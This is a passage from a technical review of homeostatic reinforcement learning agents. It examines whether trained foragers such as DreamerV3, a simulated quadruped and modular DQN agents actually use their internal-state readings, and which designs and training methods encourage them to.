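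Here again, the ranking of the agents doesn't show whether they revise their goals. DreamerV3 could come first in this test because it revises its goal, or because it walks to both resources faster than the other agents. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs to measure the time between the shift and the change of direction, and the share of runs in which the agent changes direction without a shift.

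Failure is harder to interpret than success because the shift may be unlike anything in the agent's training. If satiation normally falls slowly and jumps at meals, a sudden rise resembles a meal but a sudden fall is unfamiliar, so a network could respond sensibly to the rise and not to the fall. A fairer test would start with an agent that is both hungry and thirsty, wait until it heads for water, and then raise its hydration to the set point. This change resembles a very large drink, so an agent that uses its internal-state inputs should turn toward the food.

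### Training without the internal variables

In the ablation, agents trained without the internal variables reportedly failed completely, as did agents trained without vision. Removing the other senses did less harm, though temperature and collision sensing mattered more than smell.

An agent without vision presumably fails because it can't find anything, but an agent without its internal variables can still see food and walk to it, so its failure must have a different cause. The most obvious explanation is that the policy needs information about what the body lacks. Another possibility is that training breaks down because other parts of the learning system also use the internal variables.

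DreamerV3 has several such parts. *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025), which applies the algorithm to traffic lights, describes how they connect. An encoder compresses the current inputs into a code, z_t, while a recurrent state, h_t, carries information from the past. The model uses both to predict the reward, predict whether the episode will continue, and reconstruct the inputs. The policy and the value estimate also use h_t and z_t, and they learn from sequences that the model generates.

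Without the internal variables, the model predicts reward less accurately. In the earlier example, a meal of 0.12 units earned 0.0816 at a deficit of 0.4 and −0.0024 at a deficit of 0.05. If these situations are equally common and the model can't distinguish them, its best prediction is 0.0396 for both. The policy then trains on imagined experience in which a meal earns the same reward whether the agent is starving or full. The end of an episode is also harder to predict, because the model has no input showing that a variable is approaching its limit.

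Reconstruction may also contribute to the reported failure. A model trained to reconstruct the satiation reading must learn which events raise it, which could help it distinguish food from a rock. Without the reading, the model can learn that distinction only from the reward. This is a guess about DreamerV3's training, but if it is right, removing the reading would cause the failure even if the finished policy did not use it.

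DQN and PPO have a simpler version of the problem. The sum of future rewards includes the current drive, so with squared deviations and a single need, it can differ by up to 0.32 between deficits of 0.2 and 0.6. In the example above, going to the right resource first was worth only 0.015. An algorithm that doesn't receive the deficit as an input has to detect that small gain amid the much larger variation caused by the deficit. Having the input lets it account for this variation and learn the better action sooner, even if that action is the same at either deficit.

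The agents' complete failure is also somewhat suspicious. An agent with DreamerV3's memory could in principle keep a rough count of its meals and drinks and survive for a while on that. The count would be inaccurate, and an especially poor guide to body temperature and damage, but inaccuracy alone would probably shorten the agent's life rather than make it fail completely. EVAAA's world may be too harsh for rough counts, or the agents may never have learned to forage.

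The control suggested earlier, which gives the internal-state reading to the value estimate but not to the policy, would help show whether the ablation hurts survival by impairing training or by removing information the policy needs when choosing actions. PPO needs only a separate value network for this. DreamerV3 needs more changes because its policy takes the same inputs, h_t and z_t, as the reward predictor. The policy would need its own encoder and memory without the internal variables. If the control agents survive as well as ordinary ones, the ablation hurt survival by impairing training. If they still fail, the case that the policy itself needs the variables becomes much stronger.

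A probe would be a poor substitute in DreamerV3, because a model that learns to reconstruct its inputs probably encodes satiation in any case.

Removing one internal variable at a time would also help. If an agent uses each reading for the matching need, then one trained with every internal reading except hydration should still eat at sensible times but drink at the wrong ones. If it stops foraging altogether, the missing reading has probably disrupted learning as a whole. Removing only body temperature should do the least harm, because the agent could estimate it from its nine outside temperature readings.

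## What does the behaviour of trained foraging agents show?

Researchers who train homeostatic foragers usually record the agent's internal state and behaviour without manipulating either. These records show how well the agent regulates its body, but a policy that follows a cue correlated with its internal state could produce the same records. The best evidence that a trained policy uses its internal-state input comes from a simulated four-legged animal that ate foods of different composition. The foods looked the same and the animal had no memory, so the foods' composition could affect its behaviour only through its nutrient readings.

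### Movement as a side effect

In *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), Naoto Yoshida, Tatsuya Daikoku, Yukie Nagai and Yasuo Kuniyoshi trained simulated animals that control their own joints and have to move to reach food. According to the review by Yoshida and colleagues, the animals learned whole-body movement as a side effect of regulating their internal state, in some cases with camera images among their inputs.

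Neither this review nor a later study of nutrition by some of the same researchers mentions a test that clamped or shifted a trained animal's internal state. That is weak evidence that the 2024 study contains no such test. The animals' skill at moving doesn't show whether they use their internal-state inputs, because an animal that walks to any food it sees needs the same coordination as one that walks to food only when hungry.

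The same four researchers had compared several rewards in their 2021 workshop paper. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) report in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* that a simple reward for capturing food didn't produce homeostasis in that comparison. This is unsurprising, since an agent that earns the same reward for every capture does best to keep eating however full it is. The comparison shows that the reward matters, but it doesn't show how the agents with a homeostatic reward decide when to eat.

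### A quadruped with two nutrients

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated quadruped to balance two imaginary nutrients, red and blue. It forages in a walled area with ten red and ten blue food balls, and sets the torques of its eight joints every 0.05 seconds. Its policy receives 69 numbers:

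- 27 describe its posture and movement.
- 40 describe the food around it. The animal's surroundings divide into 20 sectors of 18 degrees, and each sector has one reading per color that rises from 0 at a distance of five meters to 1 at contact.
- 2 are its nutrient levels.

Both nutrients have a set point of 0, and the animal dies if either level leaves the range from −1 to 1. Each episode starts at random levels between −1/6 and 1/6 and lasts at most 60,000 steps, or 50 simulated minutes. The reward is 100 times the fall in the sum of the squared levels, minus small penalties for tilting and for using torque. Training took up to 150 million steps, or about 87 days of simulated life.

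In the standard body, a ball adds 0.1 to the nutrient of its color and the body burns 0.00015 of each nutrient per step, so a ball lasts about 667 steps, or 33 simulated seconds. Without food, the animal would starve about 6,667 steps after leaving the set point, and a full episode requires about 90 balls of each color.

The policy is a feedforward network that computes each action from the current inputs alone, so it can't count past meals. A separate network estimates value, so the policy network doesn't have to represent nutrient levels just to predict reward.

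### Three metabolisms

The experimenters wanted to reproduce a finding from nutritional biology. An animal that can choose freely between two foods tends to reach a characteristic total of each nutrient, its *intake target*. If it gets only one food with the wrong balance, it can't reach the target and has to compromise. Different animals settle on different compromises:

- *Closest distance*: the animal stops at the intake nearest to the target.
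- *Equal distance*: it stops when its excess of one nutrient equals its shortage of the other.
- *No interaction*: it eats until it has enough of one nutrient, however much of the other it has eaten.

Yoshida and colleagues produced these patterns by giving their quadruped three different bodies with the same reward function. The standard body, which has two independent nutrients, produces the closest-distance pattern.

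In the equal-distance body, a surplus of one nutrient is converted into the other when the other is short. For example, if red is at 0.05 and blue is at −0.08, the conversion leaves red at 0 and blue at −0.03. One nutrient therefore can't stay in surplus while the other is short.

The no-interaction body discards any red nutrient immediately, so the red level keeps its random starting value for the whole episode. Red therefore never changes the drive, so it never affects the reward, and the best policy needs only the blue reading.

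After training, the experimenters froze the networks and changed the food so that every ball, whatever its color, contained the same mixture of nutrients. The share of red nutrient in the mixture ranged from 20% to 80% across tests. Each test lasted 8,000 steps, with 20 sessions per mixture. The agents' intakes broadly followed the three expected curves.

### Could a blind animal produce the same patterns?

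Survival reveals little here about whether an agent uses its nutrient readings. An animal without those readings could eat at random moments, but at exactly the right average rate for each color. Under the diffusion approximation used earlier for the bandit, it would survive about 39,000 steps on average on the training food and would get through 8,000 steps about 98% of the time. Errors accumulate less than in the bandit because the animal burns only 9 units of each nutrient in a full episode, compared with 100 units of energy in 2,000 steps of the bandit.

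The amounts eaten are more informative. Over 8,000 steps, the body burns 1.2 units of each nutrient, which can serve as the intake target. If the share of red in the food is p, an animal that starts at the set point should eat the following number of balls:

```
closest distance:   N = 12 / [ p² + (1 − p)² ]
equal distance:     N = 24
no interaction:     N = 12 / (1 − p)
```

| Pattern | 20% red | 50% red | 80% red |
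|---|---|---|---|
| closest distance | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| equal distance | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| no interaction | 15 | 24 | 60 |
| no readings, fixed rate from training | 24 | 24 | 24 |

These numbers are calculated from the published settings, not measured. The last row applies to an animal trained with the closest-distance or equal-distance body, where the right rate is 12 balls of each color per 8,000 steps. An animal with the no-interaction body might learn a different rate, but without a reading it would still eat the same number of balls whatever they contained.

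An animal that ignored its readings could produce the same equal-distance curve, so that curve is no evidence that the policy uses them. The no-interaction curve requires the animal to eat four times as many balls when they are 80% red as when they are 20% red. The balls look the same in both tests, and in the published model the nutrient levels don't affect the joints or the food sensors. Without a memory, the animal can adjust its intake this way only by responding to its blue reading.

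The closest-distance curve is weaker evidence because the averages include only animals that survived the test. With food that is 80% red, an animal that starts at the set point dies of blue shortage if it eats 10 balls or fewer and of red surplus if it eats 28 or more. The survivors' average must therefore lie between 11 and 27, and the predicted 18 is near the middle. If blind animals varied a lot in how much they ate, excluding the dead ones would move the average toward the curve. The same bias can't explain the no-interaction result, since animals with that body can survive on anything from 11 to about 109 balls of the same food.

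The closest-distance animals also ate more of the red-rich food than the theory predicts. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the animals were short of blue and kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned in training, although those balls now contained mostly red. If so, they used their blue reading correctly but were wrong about what the food contained. But eating too much also brings them closer to the 24 balls that a blind animal would eat, so this part of the curve can't distinguish the two explanations, though a count of how often they chose each color would.

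Other evidence suggests that the equal-distance animals used their nutrient readings. Their intakes of some foods varied little, whereas the total for an animal that couldn't sense its nutrient levels and ate an average of 24 balls at random moments would typically vary by about five. The experimenters also saw the animals approach food almost periodically and then stop. While an animal with no memory stands still, its posture and its view of the food stay the same and only its nutrient readings change, so these readings are the likely trigger for its next approach. Random variation in its actions could also start it moving again, but not at regular intervals.

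In a further experiment, Yoshida and colleagues retrained animals with the closest-distance body and gave blue more weight in the reward. As the weight increased, the animals' intakes moved toward the no-interaction curve, which again requires them to eat more when the food contains less blue.

### Which food the animals chose

The experimenters also sorted the first 100 balls captured in 50 runs by the animal's internal state just before each capture. Animals with the closest-distance body selected the food they were short of. Those with the equal-distance body ate both foods only when they were short of both nutrients. This shows less selectivity than it seems to, because their body rules out a lasting surplus of one nutrient alongside a shortage of the other, so the tally mainly separates hungry animals from full ones.

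Eating at regular intervals can produce a misleading tally of this kind. For example, if an animal starts with a red level of 0.05 and eats a red ball every 667 steps regardless of its level, its red level falls to −0.05 just before every red meal. It therefore seems to eat red because it is short of red. But if it started at 0.15, it would have a surplus of 0.05 before each red meal. The quadruped's starting levels were random, so if the preference holds across the 50 runs, it is evidence against a fixed timetable.

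The simulator picks these starting levels at random, independently of where the food is, so if they predict the color of the first ball the animal eats, the internal state must have influenced the choice. The published tally doesn't test this because it pools all 100 balls, and the animal's internal state before the later ones depends on what it has already eaten.

### Agents that plan from their deficits

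The agent in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* uses its internal-state reading partly by design. It has no separate policy network. Except when it explores at random, it predicts the result of each available action and takes the action with the lowest score:

```
score(a) = d( ζ + f(ζ, u_a) Δt ) + (∂J/∂ζ) · f(ζ, u_a)
```

Here ζ contains the gaps between the internal variables and their set points, along with the agent's position and orientation, and u_a is the effect of action a on the body and surroundings. One neural network, f, learns how the state changes, and another, J, learns to estimate the total future drive. The drive function d is built in. The first term is the predicted drive just after the action, and the second is how fast the action would change the expected future drive.

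When the agent is at a food source, the first term makes the score for eating depend on the agent's deficit. If f correctly predicts that eating raises the level, a bite lowers the score when the agent is short of food and raises it when the agent has too much. Away from food, a single step hardly changes the drive, so the agent's direction depends mostly on J. Training could in principle produce a J that favors the same places whatever the agent needs.

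After training, the experimenters fed J a state in which one resource was completely depleted and everything else was at its set point, and computed its output at every position in the area. They repeated this for each of the four resources. In each case, the expected future drive was lower near the resource that the agent lacked.

Of the studies in this group, this is the clearest case in which the experimenters set the internal-state input themselves. They changed the input to J without letting the agent act, so the maps show what J learned, not where the agent went. But J directly guides the agent's movements, so the maps are closer to a test of behavior than a value estimate from the quadruped would be. A behavioral test would still need to place the agent at one position, vary its deficits and record which way it walks.

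Laurencon and colleagues (2024) test a similar agent with two resources, whose set points are 1 and 2. They start the agent with low levels of both and follow it for 6,000 to 14,000 iterations. At first its levels fall below zero. Later the levels stay close to the set points, and the agent travels mostly along the line between the two resources.

The resources never move, so that route is equally consistent with the clock-driven cycle of visits described earlier and with an agent that monitors its internal levels. After about 3,000 iterations, neither level fell below 1, so the agent was never short of the resource whose set point is 1. It may have been stocking up in advance or eating whenever it passed that resource. The agent's networks receive information about the external environment as well as the internal levels, although Laurencon and colleagues write that only interoception guided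 the agent. They recorded the internal levels but did not set them after the start.

Resting is even less informative in these agents. Above one level of muscle fatigue an agent can't run, and above a higher level it can't walk. When it gets too sleepy, it can only sleep. An agent that ignored its fatigue readings would still rest when exhausted because the simulator would force it to.

### Regression on foragers with memory

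*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies agents in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 squares with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. The agents see an area of 9 by 11 squares around them and receive their health, food, drink and energy levels. Their network includes a GRU, a recurrent layer similar to an LSTM, so they could judge their hunger from the readings or from memory of recent meals.

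Their reward depends on thresholds:

```
r = 0.1 × [ 1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5)
              + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5) ]
```

An agent earns 0.5 per step if all four levels are above 5, half their maximum, and 0.3 if one is below. Raising a level from 6 to 9 adds no reward, and overeating carries no penalty. The agent therefore doesn't need its food reading to avoid overeating, although the reading could help it decide when to look for a cow and when to look for water.

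Trained agents ate about once every 95 steps, drank more often and slept about a quarter of the time. The average intervals don't show what prompted each meal. As with the continuous-time agents, sleeping at low energy isn't evidence that the agents used their energy input, because the simulator allows sleep only when energy is below half its maximum. Even an agent that tried to sleep at random would sleep only when its energy was low.

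The researchers fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices of which food patch to revisit. The agents preferred patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, eaten less often and met fewer predators. They also favoured patches where their estimates of their own position had been less accurate, and slightly preferred those where they had spent longer. Closeness to water made no difference.

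None of these seven predictors is a bodily variable. The regression therefore gives no estimate of how much hunger, thirst, fatigue or health explains. Adding hunger as an ordinary predictor might not help either, because at any moment the agent is equally hungry whichever patch it considers. In a standard model of choice between patches, with x_i for the features of patch i and h for hunger, hunger cancels out:

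```
P(patch i) = exp(b·x_i + c·h) / Σ_j exp(b·x_j + c·h)
           = exp(b·x_i) / Σ_j exp(b·x_j)
```

Hunger can have an effect in such a model only by changing how much a feature matters. A hungry agent might give more weight to the number of cows, and a thirsty one to the distance to water. To find out, the researchers would have to include these combinations of internal state and feature in the model.

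The analysis of choices also leaves out trips that ended with a drink, because it uses the agent's position 50 steps before each time it ate at a patch. The lack of a preference for water therefore applies only to trips for food, and thirsty agents may well have gone to the lakes at other times. A model that predicts whether the agent next eats, drinks or sleeps would be more relevant. But in agents with a GRU, even a strong link between the food level and eating could come from the agent's memory of past meals rather than from its food-level input.

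The researchers also tried to decode information from the GRU, but they report decoders only for the agent's position, not for its hunger. At around 20,000 training iterations, the agents abruptly started to travel farther and make better trade-offs between food and water. They could have become better at using their internal-state inputs, or only at finding their way back to resources.

### From correlation to manipulation

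These experiments differ in what the researchers controlled and in how many other explanations remain.

| Evidence | Memory | What the experimenters set | Does the policy use the reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| levels near the set points in Laurencon and colleagues' agent | none | low starting levels | open, since a fixed route could work |
| patch choices in ForageWorld | GRU | nothing in the body | not tested |
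| food choices of the quadruped | none | random starting levels | probably |
| maps of expected future drive in the 2021 agent | none | the deficits fed to J | J does, but nobody measured movement |
| intakes of the no-interaction quadruped | none | the contents of the food | yes, for blue |

The quadruped's result comes from an intervention that changed its internal-state reading indirectly. The new food changed the animal's body, which changed the reading, and the animal changed how much it ate. The inference that the animal used the reading also depends on its policy having no memory. An animal with a recurrent policy could have learned during the test that blue balls no longer restored much blue, although it would still have needed some information from its body to learn this.

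The behaviour of Ciceri and colleagues' foragers also depends on their internal demands, but they are not part of this comparison because an evolutionary algorithm, rather than reinforcement learning, optimised their neural networks.

EVAAA's goal-revision test appears to be the only published test that clamps or shifts the internal state of a trained deep homeostatic agent. It shifts the body's state and the agent's reading of it together, and no published study appears to clamp the reading alone.

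The quadruped would suit such a test, and its code and data are public. An experimenter could gradually add 0.1 to the red reading of an animal with the closest-distance body, a change small enough to stay within the range of starting levels. If the animal relies fully on the reading, its real red level should settle 0.1 lower, meaning it eats one fewer red ball. An animal with the no-interaction body would serve as a control. Its red reading never carried useful information, so the same change should have no consistent effect on how much it eats.

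## Which designs and training methods make the agent use the input?

Designers can try to make an agent use its internal-state input by changing how the input connects to the policy, or by changing the training so that other cues are no longer enough. Studies that compare designs for homeostatic agents mostly measure how well the agents regulate themselves, not how much the trained policy depends on the input. The clearest comparison is between a single network and a set of networks that each handle one need. The set kept regulating when the experimenters fixed one bodily variable at an extreme value, but a side effect of the reward formula may explain that result. The case for the training methods is mostly theoretical, with some support from agents without a simulated body.

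### Joining all the inputs

In the simplest design, the reading is one more number in the network's input list. Yoshida's bandit agents and Yoshida and Man's pairs both work this way. The first layer multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU:

```
z = ReLU( W_ext · x_ext + W_int · x_int + b )
```

To choose by need, the network has to combine the inputs in a way that a weighted sum can't. Suppose that food is on one side of the agent and water on the other. Let s be +1 if the food is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and let n be +1 if the agent is hungry and −1 if it is thirsty. The agent should go left whenever s and n are equal. A sum a·s + b·n would have to be positive both when s and n are +1 and when they are −1, but those two sums are a + b and −(a + b). Two ReLU units solve the problem:

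```
score for left = ReLU(s + n) + ReLU(−s − n) − 1
```

The score is 1 when s and n match and −1 when they don't. A network that simply joins the inputs can therefore represent a choice that depends on need, but it has to learn the combination during training. There is little to guide that learning at the start, because neither the food's position nor the need alone predicts the right side.

### Gates and attention

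A gate builds the combination into the network by multiplying outside signals by a factor that depends on the internal state:

```
z = g(x_int) × f(x_ext)
```

In the left-or-right example, the product n·s is already the correct score. Lee and colleagues describe similar effects in hungry fruit flies, where one signaling molecule increases sensitivity to food odors and another suppresses aversive responses. They distinguish this multiplicative modulation from additive modulation, which changes how easily a neuron responds. A plain joined layer already has additive modulation, since the term W_int · x_int shifts every unit's threshold.

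Attention is a gate that multiplies signals by factors that add up to 1, so strengthening one signal weakens the others. In *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) added an attention mechanism to the policy network of agents with high-dimensional inputs and continuous motor control, to help the agents learn behavior suited to their bodily state. The abstract reports no measured gain from attention itself. Measuring one would require a comparison with an otherwise identical network without attention.

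Training can still leave a gate unused. Suppose that a network weights its food and water signals according to the two deficits:

```
weight on food = exp(c · d_food) / [ exp(c · d_food) + exp(c · d_water) ]
```

With deficits of 0.6 for food and 0.2 for water, the weight on food is 0.88 if c = 5. If c = 0, the weight is 0.5 whatever the deficits are. When c is learned, training need not move it away from zero if the agent already does well by using a clock or counting meals. A gate therefore makes the useful combination easier to learn but doesn't ensure that the network learns it.

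### A separate learner for each need

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares agents that use a single network with agents that use four. The agents move around a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner and fading with distance. At each step, an agent moves in one of four directions and absorbs whatever is at its new position. Its four internal levels start at 0.5, have a set point of 5, and each fall by 0.004 per step. The resources never run out. Each agent learns throughout a single episode of 30,000 steps.

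Both agents are deep Q-networks. They estimate each action's discounted future reward, called its *Q-value*, and usually take the action with the highest Q-value. The modular agent has four such networks, or modules. It adds their Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

| | Single network | Four modules |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | the resources on the surrounding 3×3 squares and all four internal levels | the same, for every module |
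| Reward | fall in the combined drive | each module gets the fall in its own drive |
| Size | 1.09 million weights | 1.09 million weights in total |
| Early random exploration | improves with longer periods of it | does as well or better after one step of it |
| Course of learning | overshoots the set points, then settles | settles sooner |

Adding the modules' Q-values can give the most urgent need the most influence on the total. Each module's drive is the squared deviation from its set point, so a gain of 0.15 units, roughly what a step at the center of a resource provides, earns a reward of 1.18 at a deficit of 4 and 0.13 at a deficit of 0.5. The module with the larger deficit then has about nine times the influence, provided that each module's Q-values track its own level. If a module's Q-values did not depend on its level, its influence would be the same whatever its deficit.

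A drawback of this design is that, in standard Q-learning, each module estimates future reward as if it alone would choose every later move, although the other modules will often outweigh it. The move with the highest summed value may also be one that no module ranks first. Dulberg and colleagues describe coordination between modules as an open problem, and suggest that another learning agent could reweight the drives as circumstances change.

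The single network probably did use its internal levels. When Dulberg and colleagues trained it with various set points, its average level over the last 1,000 steps was close to the set point each time. An agent with no memory that ignored its levels would have no way to tell when to leave a resource. Continued learning might have corrected some of the resulting drift in levels, but the network learned from stored experience from its whole life, so it would have been slow to adapt to a recent change.

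### What happened when one level was stuck at 20

Halfway through the 30,000 steps, Dulberg and colleagues set the fourth internal level to 20, a value neither agent had experienced, and held it there. This was a body clamp, so it also fixed the reading and that variable's contribution to the reward. The other three levels stayed stable in the modular agent, but in the single-network agent they were disturbed and didn't clearly recover. Dulberg and colleagues ran 50 agents of each kind and show the result as curves, without giving an effect size in the text.

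All four of the modular agent's modules received the strange reading. The result fits Dulberg and colleagues' expectation that modules would be less sensitive to changes in inputs that are irrelevant to them. A module rewarded only for hydration may have learned to give the other levels little weight.

The reward offers another explanation. The single network's drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers of the deviations, which ties the needs together. Suppose that one of the other levels is 1 unit short, the rest are at their set points, and the agent makes up the shortage. Its total reward, before discounting, is

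```
fourth level at 5:    √(1⁴) − √0           = 1
fourth level at 20:   √(15⁴ + 1⁴) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.0022
```

The clamp therefore cut the single network's reward for the same meal by a factor of about 450, while the modules for the other three needs received exactly the same rewards as before. Dulberg and colleagues note that a fixed level produces no drive reduction of its own, but in the combined drive it also shrinks the reward for everything else. The single network was still learning, so it may have drifted because its rewards had almost vanished rather than because the clamped reading was unfamiliar.

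Freezing both agents' weights before the clamp would separate the two explanations. So would repeating the test with a plain sum of squared deviations, because the clamped term would then cancel out of the reward. In the existing experiment, a change of course in the first few steps would point to a response to the clamped reading, while a slow decline would point to continued learning.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) found that modular agents were more robust than non-modular ones across changing environments and coped better as the number of needs grew. It attributes this to exploration that arises from competition between the modules and to a more efficient representation of the task. The study supports modular designs as good regulators, but it leaves open whether the modules rely more on their internal-state inputs, because neither explanation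 implies that they do.

### Internal state as context

Lee and colleagues propose giving internal state a special role in the agent's design. In their paper, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2026 according to AlphaGalileo, the designer separates the rules by which the body changes from those of the outside world, lets the body and the world affect each other only through limited channels, and derives the reward from the body. They then suggest using the internal state to modulate the rest of the network. In earlier work that they cite, a second network receives a context signal and adjusts the weights and activity of the main network, so that different contexts use different parts of it. This reduced the tendency of new learning to overwrite old.

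One argument for using internal state to modulate a network is that it is more stable than the outside world. But that stability gives the modulating network little to learn from. Hunger also doesn't indicate whether the agent is in a forest or a desert. A network that selects its parts by need would keep its knowledge of food separate from its knowledge of water, but it would use the same parts to find food in both places, so learning in one could still overwrite what it had learned in the other.

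The paper has no experiments, and it leaves one proposed use, adjusting exploration inside a deep network, to future research. According to AlphaGalileo, first author Sungwoo Lee says the group plans to study how bodily damage changes an agent's attention and planning.

### Wiring internal state into exploration

A designer who doesn't want to depend on training can connect the internal state to the choice of action by hand. *Interoceptive machine framework* suggests letting it set the *temperature* τ, which controls how random the agent's choices are:

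```
π(a | s, v) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / τ(v) )
```

Here s is the outside situation, v is the internal state, and Q is the value of each action. A low temperature τ makes the agent take the highest-valued action nearly every time, and a high one makes it choose more evenly among the actions. If τ changes with v, the internal state will affect behavior wherever the actions differ in value.

The input may still have the wrong effect. Suppose an agent assigns Q-values of 1 to food, 0.5 to water and 0 to rest. At a temperature of 0.25, it goes to food 87% of the time and to water 12%. At a temperature of 1, it goes to food 51% of the time and to water 31%. The agent chooses food most often at both temperatures, however thirsty it is, because Q in this formula doesn't depend on the internal state. It would score above zero on the divergence measure described earlier, but its need score for water could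 be negative if thirst lowered the temperature.

The review leaves open whether a worsening internal state should lower the temperature, so that the agent sticks to what it knows, or raise it, so that the agent searches more widely. It cites biological support for both. For hunger, Lee and colleagues favor the first option, in which a hungry animal exploits the food sources it knows and a full one explores. That works while the known sources last, but a hungry agent needs to search if its food has moved, as it does in Yoshida's bandit.

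Training can also undo the link. If the scores in the formula come from a policy network that receives the internal state, the network can learn to increase them as the temperature rises, which cancels the temperature's effect. The guarantee holds only if the scores don't depend on the internal state, but in that case the link can't make a thirsty agent prefer water.

### Starting episodes at every level

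Starting episodes at random internal levels exposes a network to large deficits even after it has learned to avoid them. It also means that a recurrent policy no longer starts from a known level. None of the homeostatic studies discussed so far compares random starts with fixed ones.

Starting episodes at random energy levels adds little experience of hunger when the episodes are long. In Yoshida's bandit, an agent that knows where the food is and eats at every opportunity gains an average of 0.058 units of energy per step. From an energy of −0.8, it returns to the set point in about 14 steps, which is 0.7% of a 2,000-step episode. Cutting episodes to 100 steps raises the share to 14%, but the agent then learns less about the long-term results of its actions.

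Very low starts also waste training time. An agent that begins at −0.92 without knowing which arm holds the food dies after two misses. This happens about 40% of the time even if it tries two different arms, so many of these deaths give no information about its policy.

A replay buffer could also help the agent learn to use its internal-state input. Dulberg and colleagues' agents start far below their set points only once, but their buffer holds 30,000 steps, enough for a whole life, so they can keep learning from that early deprivation. PPO has no replay buffer, so an agent trained with it would have to be deprived again to keep learning from that state.

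### Making the cues unreliable

A cue that varies independently of the body can't replace the internal-state reading. In the maze experiment by Déletang and colleagues, agents followed the pill reliably when the type of floor varied independently of it. For a homeostatic agent, the designer could randomize the time of day and the energy level independently at the start of each episode.

Slightly weakening the correlation between the clock and the deficit may not be enough to make the agent use its deficit reading. The earlier network has one weight for the deficit and one for a clock. If the clock equals the deficit plus a random error, only a policy that ignores the clock is perfect. But shifting the weight from the clock to the deficit takes about 400 times as long as learning to eat roughly the right amount if the errors are a tenth as large as the typical deficit, and about 7 times as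 long if they are as large as the typical deficit.

*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* tested a similar idea on agents without a simulated body. They estimated their state by combining what they observed with a prediction, and the best combination depends on how noisy each source is:

```
estimate = K · observation + (1 − K) · prediction
K = σ²_prediction / ( σ²_prediction + σ²_observation )
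```

Agents learned to rely more on observation only if observation was the less noisy of the two sources in training. If neither source has any noise, every weighting of the two gives the same estimate, so training doesn't favor any particular weighting. Modular agents readily learned the right balance. Agents with a single network needed 100,000 more trials, ten times the earlier amount of training, and still did worse on new tasks.

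An agent can predict its energy level by counting its meals, and its energy reading is an observation of the same quantity. A designer can't shuffle the agent's memory of its meals as one can shuffle a clock, but can make the prediction drift by varying the metabolism. If Yoshida's simulated body burned a random amount between 0.04 and 0.06 units at each step, the typical error in the prediction would take over 400 steps to reach the size of one meal. If it instead burned 0.055 at every step of one episode and 0.045 at every step of another, an agent that assumed 0.05 would be off by a full meal after 24 steps. None of the homeostatic studies discussed here tests whether varying the metabolism makes agents use the reading more.

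Making cues uninformative during training keeps the agent from learning to use them to anticipate changes. An agent trained with an uninformative clock can't prepare for a cold night, even if nightfall would reliably predict the cold where it later operates. The designer also has to know which cues to treat this way, and may miss one.

### Sudden changes in the body

After a sudden, unannounced change in energy, the agent can no longer estimate its energy correctly from elapsed time or the number of meals eaten, but its internal-state input is still accurate. Suppose Yoshida's agent is at its set point and loses 0.3 units without warning. Returning to the set point earns a total reward of 100 × 0.3² = 9 before discounting, and an agent that keeps eating by the clock earns none of it. Repeated changes of this kind would therefore reward the agent directly for using the input.

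The jump also creates noise. Unless the designer leaves the jump out of the reward, the agent receives −9 for whatever action it was taking, and the algorithm briefly makes that action less likely.

A sudden jump in an internal level, meant to encourage the agent to use its reading of that level, should stay within the viable range and leave the agent able to recover. Dulberg and colleagues' clamp, though also a sudden change during training, is a poor model for this method. It happened only once and held the fourth level at 20, far outside the familiar range, whatever the agents did. The agents could only learn from their new experience that the level no longer responded to their actions. The accidents in Yoshida and Man's field environment are closer to the method, but the victim has to wait for its partner. No homeostatic study discussed here compares training with and without recoverable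 jumps.

### Hiding the other inputs

The designer can also blank out a competing input in a random share of episodes. In the two-weight network, if the clock equals the deficit and reads zero in a fraction p of episodes, the average squared error is proportional to

```
(1 − p)(w_d + w_c − 1)² + p(w_d − 1)²
```

For any p above zero, this reaches its minimum only at w_d = 1 and w_c = 0, so the network learns to rely entirely on its energy reading. But a deep network that can tell when the clock is missing can learn to follow the clock when it is present and the energy reading when it isn't. Such an agent would do well without a clock and still follow the clock when the two cues conflict. To prevent this, training has to include episodes in which the clock is present but wrong.

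Blurring the camera images helped Liu and colleagues' robot arms, though better use of the force input may not explain all of the benefit. This is the closest measured benefit, and none of the homeostatic studies discussed here reports an equivalent experiment.

Hiding an input removes all the information in it. An agent without vision can't find food, so its hunger has little effect on where it goes. It would be better to hide only the clock, or only the landmark that marks mealtimes, if the designer can isolate them. Hiding the cue for a few steps has little effect on a recurrent policy, because its memory retains the earlier time, so the cue has to stay hidden for most of an episode.

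An agent with an LSTM could estimate its energy level from a count of meals in its memory instead of using its energy input. The designer could erase this count by resetting the LSTM at random moments, so that the agent would have to use the input to determine its energy level. But the reset would also erase the location of the food, so an agent might starve afterward even if it was using the input.

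## Can a designer predict or steer the agent through its internal variables?

A homeostatic agent looks easier to oversee than most trained networks because its needs are explicit numbers. If its energy is low and its hydration is normal, an overseer expects it to look for food. The overseer could call it back by raising its energy or changing the target. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that homeostasis matters for AI alignment and safety. It builds on blog posts from 2017 and 2018 about homeostasis-based goals and agents that people can interrupt.

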